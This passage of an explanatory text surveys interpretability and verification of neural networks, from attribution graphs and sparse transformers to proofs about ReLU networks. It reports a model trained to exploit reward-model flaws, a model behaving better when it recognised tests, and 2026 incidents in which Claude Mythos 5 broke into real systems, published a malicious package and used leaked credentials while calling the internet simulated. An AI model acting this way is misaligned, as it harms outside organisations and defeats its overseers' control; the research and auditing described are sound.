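| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Haiku answers "Sacramento" |

This explanation passed a perturbation test, and the researchers had labelled and grouped the features before they saw the results. It is incomplete, because the graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Haiku seems to use the two-step route and this shortcut at the same time.

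The method can also reveal steps that the output does not show. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", Haiku activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the next line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

### How often the method works

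Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and they say that even these cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

The graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why the model attended to one token and not another. For example, Haiku correctly picks option B when given three options for the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows that it answered "B" because a feature marked B as the correct option, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year. For other prompts, the features fail to reproduce most of the relevant activity. This happened with a garbled request for malicious software, where the researchers could not trace what led Haiku to refuse.

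The substitute may also reach the same answer as the model through different steps. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a version with separate features for each layer shows a chain of seven steps, all about Copenhagen. The version they prefer turns the chain into a single step, which is easier to read but may hide how the model works.

They tested the graphs' accuracy by removing one feature at a time and measuring the effect on others. The predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean the same order. They also made the same disturbances in the repaired substitute and the original model. The effects were similar one layer later but diverged increasingly in later layers. Broad claims such as "Dallas leads to Texas" are therefore better supported than detailed ones about how strongly one feature affects another many layers away.

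The human labels are another source of error. Addition is a useful check because researchers can test a feature on every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had mislabelled some features when they relied only on the example texts. One that seemed to mean "the sum ends in 5" responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Labels for vaguer concepts, such as grounds for refusing a request, are probably even less reliable.

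The weights between features do not depend on the prompt, so the researchers could also draw what they call a "connectome" of the substitute. They could read the part for addition, where features for pairs of final digits feed into features for the final digit of the answer. Most of the other connections were hard to interpret. Graphs of single prompts were clearer because they include the activations as well as the weights. Neuroscientists studying the worm also learned much more from its wiring once they had recordings of its neurons.

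Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have rebuilt the method for openly available models, including versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen, so it is not limited to Anthropic's own models.

A simpler tool, the linear probe, would be enough for some questions. It is a weighted sum of activations that researchers train on labelled examples to detect one property, such as whether the text is about Texas. Lindsey and colleagues accept that probes may be enough to test an existing hypothesis. They think their graphs are mainly useful for finding hypotheses that nobody would have guessed, such as that the model plans when it writes poems.

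### Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs

The Dallas experiments predict the effects of interventions, but users of a language model care more about how it will behave on inputs that nobody has tried. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's activations on familiar inputs could predict that behaviour.

Li and colleagues trained 270 small models to judge whether strings of brackets were correct. Two rules gave the right answer for every training string, so a model could score perfectly in training by following either. Under the counting rule, a string is correct if it has as many opening as closing brackets. Under the nesting rule, each closing bracket must also come after its opening partner. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()", but only the counting rule accepts "())(". The researchers kept strings like this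 last one for the final test.

All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but this did not predict how they would judge the new ones. Some followed the counting rule and others came close to the nesting rule. Another 18 judged the new strings by their first bracket alone, although that rule would have failed on the familiar strings.

The researchers then looked at the models' attention heads, the parallel attention operations within each layer. In some models, a head distinguished positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from other positions, which is the information the nesting rule requires. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. About a third of the models that mostly followed the rule had no such head.

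Predictions based on a model's training settings were competitive with those from other methods. The table gives the probability that each method ranks a model that follows the nesting rule above one that does not. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Information used | Training settings seen before | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Presence of a nesting head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
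| Five statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Researchers do not need to examine a model's activations to predict its behaviour if they have already seen how models with the same number of layers and the same training settings behave. Activations help when the settings are new, which is closer to the situation of a developer with a new kind of model.

An attention head can predict a model's behaviour without producing it. When Li and colleagues made all the attention heads treat every token equally, some models followed the nesting rule less, but others followed it more. In the models that followed it more, the heads had been tracking the nesting of the new strings while interfering with the rule. This reversal appeared only when the researchers classified heads by what they did on the new strings. When they classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as they had for prediction,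 disabling attention tended to weaken the nesting rule.

A second experiment separates prediction from explanation more clearly. Among 79 models that turn English statements into questions, a certain type of attention head again predicted which grammatical rule a model would apply to unfamiliar sentences. Disabling those heads changed the models' accuracy on those sentences by less than one percentage point on average, so the heads helped predict the models' behaviour but did little to cause it.

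Knowing the mechanism may still improve predictions. Li and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that features with a causal role on familiar inputs predict errors on unfamiliar ones better than other features do. They also cite Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who inspected the attention patterns of a model doing a counting task, worked out how those patterns might fail, and built a "visual illusion" to test the idea. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) proposes making such tests routine. Its example is a translation model with a gender bias. The model may be using professions as a stand-in for gender, or it may be using gender directly. Both explanations are reproducible, so researchers can only tell which is right by testing their different predictions on new data.

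An obvious alternative to all these methods is to run the model on the new input. Testing the bracket models on a few strings like "())(" would have shown at once which rule each one followed. Looking inside is worth the effort when nobody knows which inputs to try, or when the situation is too rare, expensive or dangerous to set up. Li and colleagues do not show that their approach works in those cases. They knew both candidate rules in advance and had hundreds of models to compare, while the developer of a large language model usually has only a few.

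### Networks built to be readable

A developer could also train a network to be simpler. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most of the weights to zero throughout training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each unit then has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many units.

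The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze the rest of the model at its average activation. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary (dense) models that predict text equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

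Averages can leak information about the input, as they did in Dhawan's tests on the fly model. Gao and colleagues avoided that particular leak by computing their averages over the whole training distribution rather than from the input under test, but they still consider averaging an imperfect check.

The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe completely:

1. One unit becomes active at any quotation mark.
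2. Another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
3. When the string is about to end, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark.
4. The head copies the value of the second unit, which determines the closing mark.

The researchers used the circuit for closing lists to predict when the model would fail. The model has to choose between one closing bracket and two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. It does this by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and comparing the average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens averages 0.2, and a flat list with one averages 0.1, so the model closes both correctly. But if the nested list grows to 20 tokens, its average falls to 0.1, and the model should close it with one bracket instead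 of two. If a comment before a flat list contains a stray opening bracket, the average should rise to 0.2, and the model should add an extra closing bracket.

Both failures occurred in the complete model, not just in the isolated circuit. The failure on long lists also occurred in dense models of similar ability. The account led to correct predictions about inputs that the researchers had not used to find the circuit, which is strong evidence for it. Someone testing the model with many long lists might have found that weakness without looking inside, but the researchers learned from the circuit where to look and why the failure happens.

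Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the best dense models. Keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult. Although the researchers chose tasks that looked simple, each circuit they interpreted by hand took about a day's work.

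The researchers have also tried to connect a sparse model to a dense one, using trained "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and sent the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. If this worked at scale, people could study the more readable sparse model to understand the dense one, though they would still have to show that both use the same mechanism.

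*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights in sparse models and in dense ones, including Pythia-70m. It finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of the dense models. This makes a list of the sparse models' weights somewhat more like a wiring diagram that a person can read, but the explanations of single weights still have to be combined into an account of the whole model.

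### Looking for a planted objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether researchers could discover that a model has an objective it was not supposed to have, which small tasks with known answers do little to show. They deliberately trained a model to pursue such an objective. The model had learned about supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and it exploited these flaws whenever it could. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

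Three teams with access to the weights and the training data found the objective. Between them, they used sparse features, searches through the data and conversations designed to provoke odd behaviour. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and it failed. This is evidence that access matters, but the design does not separate the benefit of the weights from that of the training data. A team with the data could search it for descriptions of the flaws, which is much simpler than tracing a circuit.

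Lindsey and colleagues inspected the internals of a model of this type. One of the supposed flaws was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and when someone asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features for the reward models' biases were active in every conversation with a user, including those where the biases made no difference to the answer. Suppressing these features changed the soup answer to "vegetables". However, most of the influence towards chocolate came from the model's general tendency to mention it in recipes, rather than from the objective.

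Finding a planted objective is also easier than showing that a model has none. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss an important computation in many cases, so finding nothing suspicious would lower their estimate of the danger only slightly.

### How ambitious interpretability should be

Results like these have divided researchers over what to aim for. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that probes built on sparse features had no consistent advantage over simpler methods. Smith and colleagues (2025), an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, got similarly disappointing results on practical tasks and made research on sparse features a lower priority. In one of their tests, ordinary linear probes were better than sparse-feature probes at recognising kinds of harmful request missing from the training examples. Members of the same group later argued for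 a "pragmatic" approach, in which researchers start from a concrete safety problem and use the simplest tool that works.

Gao and colleagues are more hopeful about understanding whole mechanisms, but they admit that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". They suggest two approaches. One is to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and look for patterns that recur in larger models. The other is to train a readable counterpart to a frontier model for one important area, such as deception or refusal, rather than try to explain the whole model.

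The two camps are partly addressing different problems. A probe needs labelled examples, so it suits a developer who already knows what to look for. It takes little enough computing power to run all the time, and partly explaining the mechanism may not make it any more accurate. The case for sparse features and circuits is stronger when the problem is unknown, as in the auditing experiment. But there is still little evidence that they find important unknown problems in large models, and do so sooner than careful testing would. A convincing circuit may also be only one of several that fit the same behaviour.

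### Inspecting models before release

Some developers now include internal inspection in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. In the 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported activations linked to recognising that a situation was a test. When its researchers suppressed these activations, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. The model's answers alone would not have shown that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test.

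The incidents of 2026 are a harder case. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case, in which the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it access.

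Anthropic published a detailed assessment of its four incidents in September. In each, a model had to break into a practice target and retrieve a secret. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a company's database.

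Anthropic first said that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. It based this on the models' written reasoning, in which Mythos 5 repeatedly called the internet simulated. The September assessment withdrew this explanation as too confident. When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly judged the systems to be real for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now describes the reasoning as biased towards continuing the task, and the behaviour as reckless.

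The most informative experiments changed the transcript and ran the model again from that point:

| Change to the transcript | Behaviour of Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Added signs that the system was real | wrote far more often that it might be real (88% against 11%), but went ahead about as often |
| Added a plain statement that the host was on the public internet | never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative |
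| Reminded it of the task's limits just before the action | stopped in 90% of runs |
| Gave the same reminder three turns earlier | stopped in 40% of runs |

These tests perturb the input and require no knowledge of what any unit does. They show that the model's stated view of its surroundings had little influence on its actions unless the evidence was unambiguous, so a developer who had read only that view would have predicted its actions wrongly.

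Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's activations with a tool that describes them in a paragraph of ordinary language, although the descriptions sometimes contain fabricated details. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the environment simulated at 234 of its actions, and at 44 of these (19%) the tool's description suggested that the environment was real. Another tool detected activity related to words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions where the model's reasoning called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in comparable text. In 4% of the model's answers to follow-up questions, the first tool described the model as constructing a justification. The model may have been rationalising, or the tool may just have been describing an answer that argued for carrying on. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and weakly suggestive of a gap between what the model wrote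 and its internal state. Its researchers placed more trust in the written reasoning and the follow-up answers, mainly because they have more experience interpreting them.

None of this gave any warning. Milder forms of these tendencies were already known. In a risk report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had called the model the best-aligned it had released, but noted that it sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles. Anthropic did not predict how far a model would go or in which circumstances. The company had never tried a security exercise that had no solution within the permitted limits and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

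Even a direct comparison between two versions of the model gave little warning. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that teach a model to accept failure when a task is impossible, and another without them. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, so the company released it. Anthropic now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

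The failure in these incidents lay mainly in the choice of situations to examine, so they are not a fair test of interpretability. But they do show that full access to a model is of little use by itself. Anthropic had all of Mythos 5's weights and could have run the model in the same situation before release, but someone would have had to think of that situation first.

The company has since recreated it in simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only when their reasoning described the setting as simulated, which it was, so it is uncertain how they would act on the real internet. Anthropic has added such scenarios to its pre-release tests, but it expects that other gaps remain because the range of conditions in which a model might misbehave is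 too large to test fully.

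## Proofs about networks whose every weight is known

A guarantee avoids the problem of untested situations because it covers a whole set of inputs at once. For an artificial network, it has this form:

for every x in X, f(x) lies in S

Here f is the network, X is the set of permitted inputs and S is the set of acceptable outputs. For a network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions, X might contain every situation in which another plane is close and straight ahead, and S every output that advises a turn. The guarantee covers only inputs in X, so its usefulness depends on the choice of X as well as on the proof.

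### Bounds and cases

A network with one input and two units is enough to show the difficulty:

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

Each "max" is a ReLU, the most common unit in the networks that researchers try to verify. It passes on a positive total and outputs zero otherwise. Suppose x can be anything from 0 to 2, and we want to find the range of y.

The quick method is to bound each unit separately. The first unit lies between 0 and 2, and the second between 0 and 1, so their difference, y, lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This range is correct but too wide, because y could only reach −1 if x were 0 and 2 at the same time. It proves that y stays below 3, but not that y never exceeds 1.

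The exact method splits the inputs at x = 1, where the second unit switches on, and works out the formula for y in each part. Below 1, the second unit is off and y = x. Above 1, both units are on and y = x − (x − 1) = 1, so the true range is 0 to 1. Splitting alone is not enough, because bounding the units separately in the upper half still gives a range of 0 to 2.

Each unit can be on or off, so a network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ cases, one for each combination of on and off units. A single layer with one input has at most n + 1 cases, because each unit switches at most once as the input increases. But if each unit responds to a different input, all 2ⁿ combinations can occur. With 300 units, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

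### Why no method is fast for every network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying that a ReLU network has a given property is NP-complete. Strictly, the NP-complete problem is finding a permitted input that breaks the property. Such an input can be checked quickly by running the network, but no known method always finds one quickly when one exists. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them, and computer scientists have looked for one since the 1970s.

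3-SAT, the best-known NP-complete problem, is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of three-variable conditions such as "A or B or not C". A ReLU network can represent the whole list, with an input for each variable that is 0 for false and 1 for true. One output reaches 1 only if every condition holds, and a second rises above zero if any input lies between 0 and 1. A tool that could quickly verify every ReLU network could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT.

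*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. According to *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026), verification stays hard when random noise is added to the weights, which suggests that the hard cases don't depend on finely adjusted weights.

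These results concern the worst case, and many useful networks are far from it. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains how Reluplex, an algorithm introduced by Katz and colleagues, avoids trying every combination of on and off units. It first ignores the units' on–off behaviour and solves the remaining linear problem. The bounds it finds along the way often show that a unit must be on, or must be off, for every permitted input. It then tries both states only for the units that remain uncertain. Katz and colleagues used this method to prove several properties of 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 ReLUs.

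### What verifiers can handle in 2026

An annual competition measures progress since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 13 tools on 3,373 questions in the main track. For each question, a tool had to prove within a time limit that a property holds, or find an input that violates it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It bounds the network's output with linear functions of the input, and splits the problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose.

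| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Proved by the winner | Disproved | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence filters for chatbots | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 905,000–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifier VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

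When Katz and colleagues originally studied the aircraft networks, a single question could take days, and some runs never finished. Three tools now settle all 186 questions with a limit of about two minutes per question.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove things about it. The competition's winner settled every question about a network with 138 million parameters but failed on more than a third of those about transformers with fewer than 80,000. Difficulty depends more on how far the inputs may vary and how many units could switch as a result. Even so, GPT-3 has over a thousand times as many parameters as the largest network in the competition.

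The properties are also modest. A typical one is that an image classifier still gives the right answer if every colour value in a particular picture changes slightly. One network in the competition classified 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66% of the test images, α,β-CROWN proved that the answer stays correct if no colour value changes by more than 2/255 of its full range. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 classified 57.2% of images correctly, and its answer was proved to stay correct under such changes for 35.5%. None of these proofs applies to a picture outside the test set.

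Of these examples, the sentence filters are the closest to a chatbot. A separate language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network then classifies the sentence, for instance by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The researchers paraphrased each sentence, drew a box around the resulting points and checked whether the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. A proof does not cover paraphrases whose points fall outside the box, and a counterexample may be a point that no real sentence produces.

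Verifiers are programs and have bugs. The winner gave one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94 that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Many verifiers also reason about exact numbers, while computers calculate with rounded ones, so a property that holds in exact arithmetic can fail by a tiny margin on a real machine.

An incorrect proof is harder to detect than an incorrect counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 questions about vision transformers, 77 more than the winner did. The organisers counted them as correct because nobody produced a counterexample, but the lack of one doesn't show that the proofs are right. In the long term, the organisers want to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

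### A hypothesis that turned out to be false

NP-completeness does not show how slow the best method must be. To set a lower limit on its running time, computer scientists often assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Under ETH, there is a fixed number c above zero such that every method for solving 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it with an algorithm that an AI model had discovered. Both results have proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits an internal Claude model with its result. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from a much smaller factor, it is

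2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

For any fixed c > 0, this exponent is smaller than cn once n is large enough. But the running time still grows much faster than any fixed power of n. 3-SAT and network verification remain NP-complete, and nobody knows a fast method for either.

The refutation of ETH removes the support for results that assumed it, including one on exact verification. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) studies how the time needed to decide whether a network can ever give a positive output depends on its number of layers, ℓ, and of inputs, d. Known algorithms take about N^((ℓ−1)d) steps, where N is the length of the network's description. With three layers and five inputs, doubling N multiplies the work by about 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If ETH were true, no algorithm could make the exponent grow substantially more slowly than (ℓ + d)².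 Since ETH is false, a better algorithm may exist, or the limit may hold for another reason.

The discovery doesn't make verifiers faster. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. A faster method for 3-SAT also doesn't automatically speed up other problems, since translating them into 3-SAT can add many variables.

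### Language models

The number of possible prompts for a language model grows exponentially with prompt length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every input in the worst case. It argues that practical verification requires a set of inputs with enough structure to handle as a group, such as all strings that match a pattern.

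Access to the weights lets a verifier check many inputs at once, as in the two-unit example. However, verifiers work best on continuous ranges of numbers, and text is made of discrete tokens.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied such methods to attention heads inside GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. Earlier researchers had given the same label to two heads that both seem to detect when a name appears twice. Zhang and colleagues took 60 prompts with a repeated name and tried to prove that each head would keep giving most attention to the same token if the numbers representing each token varied by up to 0.0005. They succeeded for all 60 prompts with one head but for only one prompt with the other.

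These neighbourhoods are very small. Zhang and colleagues estimate that even a variation of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. The certificates therefore cover only one prompt that a user could type, the original. They are better suited to comparing parts of a model than to guaranteeing what it will do with new text.

The method also becomes less effective as models grow. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, it certified 41.1% of the cases tested, although a search for counterexamples found none in 90.9%. Each case took about 45 minutes. For layers after the first, Zhang and colleagues estimated part of the error by sampling and multiplied it by a safety factor. This gives a weaker guarantee than a strict proof, though they also provide a looser formula that needs no sampling.

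### How understanding shortens a proof

A verifier usually treats a network as a large collection of formulas and uses no information about how the network solves its task. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether explaining a network's mechanism could shorten proofs about it. They trained small transformers, with one attention layer and no MLP, to pick the largest number in a list. They then proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy, using different amounts of detail about how the models worked.

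A hypothetical example shows why understanding helps. Suppose a model's input is a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Running the model on all of them would prove exactly how accurate it is.

Now suppose researchers find that the model gives each number about three times as much attention as the number one below it, and that it answers correctly whenever the largest number gets at least 70% of the attention. They can group the inputs by their largest number and next-largest distinct number (the runner-up). The worst input in each group has one copy of the largest number and three of the runner-up. If the runner-up is two lower, the largest number still gets 1 / (1 + 3/9) = 75% of the attention, so the model answers every input in the group correctly. If the runner-up is only one lower, the share may fall to 1 / (1 + 3/3) = 50%, and the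 proof has to count every input in the group as a possible error.

| Proof | Cases to check | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 16,777,216 | exact |
| Check the worst input in each group | 2,080 | at least 93.9% |
| Check the groups, then run every doubtful input | 1,026,334 | exact |

The second proof is about 8,000 times shorter than the first, but it leaves out 6.1% of the inputs. The model answers many of these correctly. For the list 40, 39, 5, 2, for example, the largest number gets 75% of the attention and the model's answer is correct, but the proof leaves the list out because it belongs to a group whose worst member fails the check.

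Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a network shortens proofs about it. They also found that the quality of the guarantee can help grade an explanation. If the researchers in the example were wrong about the attention, most groups would fail the check and the guaranteed accuracy would fall sharply. This test is stricter than trying an explanation on selected inputs, as in much interpretability work, although two different explanations could still lead to equally good proofs.

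The main obstacle is the many small, apparently random effects in a trained network that the explanation leaves out. A proof has to assume that they all push towards an error at once. For example, 100 such effects of size 0.01 could add up to 1 in the worst case, but would typically add up to about 0.1 if their directions were random. These pessimistic assumptions accumulate as a calculation passes through the network. Gross and colleagues also made little progress in shortening the part of the proof about what the attention head copies to the output. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later works that use compact proofs, but a one-layer model that compares numbers is still far simpler than a chatbot.

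### Estimating behaviour without running the network

A rough estimate of how frequently a network does something is often enough. The usual method is to run the network on random inputs and count, but accuracy improves slowly as samples are added. Suppose a ReLU's input is drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A formula gives the unit's average output directly as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging 10,000 random samples would typically miss this by about 0.006, and making the error ten times smaller would take 100 times as many samples.

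Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, want to do the same for whole networks. Their paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that estimates a network's average output from its weights, without running it. For wide networks with random weights, the estimates are more accurate than those from sampling. The method does not yet handle the structure that training gives the weights, and ARC expects trained networks to be much more difficult.

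Researchers hope to use a network's weights to estimate the probability of rare failures. If a model does something dangerous on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have a 99% chance of missing it. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's research, reports that methods using the weights estimate rare outputs better than random sampling does. It also describes the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that an algorithm using the network's structure can estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well.

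Such an algorithm might not help anyone understand the network. *Competing with sampling* says the explanation it uses could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. Even small networks are hard to explain. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that researchers have yet to explain fully. The algorithm would also produce an estimate rather than a guarantee.

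Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that nobody can efficiently find certain planted behaviours in some networks, even with full access to the weights.

### What a proof about weights leaves out

The sets X and S need exact definitions. "The plane turns left" is easy to state in terms of a network's outputs, but nobody has a formula for "the answer is harmless". Developers could train a second network to recognise harmful answers and prove that the first never produces an answer the second classifies as harmful. The proof would not rule out harmful answers that the second network misclassifies as harmless.

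Whether an output is safe also depends on the setting. A command that deletes a file may be harmless on a practice machine but destroy someone's work on a real one. When Anthropic's models broke into outside systems in 2026, one cause was a configuration error, which no proof about the weights alone could have ruled out.

Agents pose a deeper problem for proofs. A network that runs once on an input of limited length always finishes, so in principle someone could check every case. An agent, by contrast, runs its model repeatedly, saves notes and uses tools, including programs it writes itself. With unlimited time and memory, it can carry out any computation that an ordinary program can.

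In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. The same limit applies to questions about safety, such as whether a program will ever delete a certain file. Suppose a checker could answer that question correctly for every program. To find out whether a program P stops, someone could write a new program that runs P without giving it access to the file, and then deletes the file. The new program deletes the file exactly when P stops, so the checker could be used to decide whether any program stops. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the checker cannot exist. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, extends this result to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or all lack.

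It is still possible to prove things about a particular agent. Engineers often prove properties of individual programs, usually ones they wrote with a proof in mind. Real computers also have limited memory, so checking every possible state would settle the question, but there are far too many states to check one by one. A more practical approach is to restrict the agent. If it can delete files only through a small separate program, a proof that this program never deletes files in certain folders is enough to show that the agent can't delete them either, as long as it has no way around the program.

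### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed extending this idea to powerful AI under the name "guaranteed safe AI". Their approach has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI's actions lead only to those outcomes. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

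This approach is attractive because nobody has to understand the AI itself. A powerful system could propose a plan together with a proof that the plan is safe, and a much simpler program could check the proof. AI has also made proofs much easier to produce. The refutation of ETH came with machine-checked proofs, and over two months an AI coding agent wrote most of Vibecheck, the verifier that finished second in the 2026 competition.

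One set of questions in the competition already combines a neural network controller, equations for the machine it controls, and a second network that marks which states are safe. The task is to determine whether the machine will remain safe from every state marked as safe. Three tools settled all 12 questions, and the answer was yes for six and no for six. But the machines have only two to six changing quantities, such as position and speed, and the networks have at most about 4,000 parameters.

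Critics doubt that the method can go far beyond such cases, mainly because of the world model it requires. To prove that a new drug will not harm anyone, for example, a verifier would need an accurate model of the human body. Nobody has one, and a logically valid proof based on a wrong model can still fail to protect a patient. Defining harm across all of human life may be just as difficult. Supporters reply that a cautious model can allow for uncertainty, and that narrow guarantees for power grids or vehicles would still be valuable.

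The critics have the stronger case about general-purpose assistants. Better AI mathematicians make it easier to derive conclusions from assumptions, but checking the assumptions still requires measurements. The approach is much more promising for a machine with a few well-measured parts and a clear definition of failure.

### What a proof about a simulated brain would need

Some guarantees about a brain simulation are easy to prove but are almost no help in predicting what the animal will do. In the fly brain model that Shiu and colleagues built, for example, a neuron cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds after a spike, so no neuron can exceed about 455 spikes a second, whatever input the model receives.

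A guarantee about behaviour would be much harder to prove, partly because a brain's activity feeds back on itself, so a verifier has to follow every neuron through every time step. With 127,400 neurons and one-millisecond steps, one simulated second contains about 127 million points at which a neuron may or may not fire, compared with 300 ReLUs in each aircraft network. Dhawan's adversarial tests on the smaller flyvis model avoided this problem by searching for harmful inputs instead of trying to prove that none exist.

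Chaos would make it even harder. If small differences grow at a rate of 0.1 per millisecond, as in the earlier example, they become about 22,000 times larger in 100 milliseconds. Any correct bound has to include every possible course of activity, so it would soon be too wide to predict individual spikes. Researchers would have to look for properties that hold despite the chaos, such as a limit on the total activity of a group of neurons.

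A proof about the living animal would also have to allow for unknown physiology. One way is to include the uncertain quantities in X, along with the inputs, and prove that the property holds for every plausible value. For the two-neuron circuit described earlier, it is simple to prove that neither neuron can settle above 1 at any positive gain. But if the gain could be anywhere between 0.5 and 2, nobody could prove that the pair always returns to balance, because it does not at the upper end of that range. Ladner and colleagues report that one verifier, NNV, can already handle networks whose weights vary within set limits.

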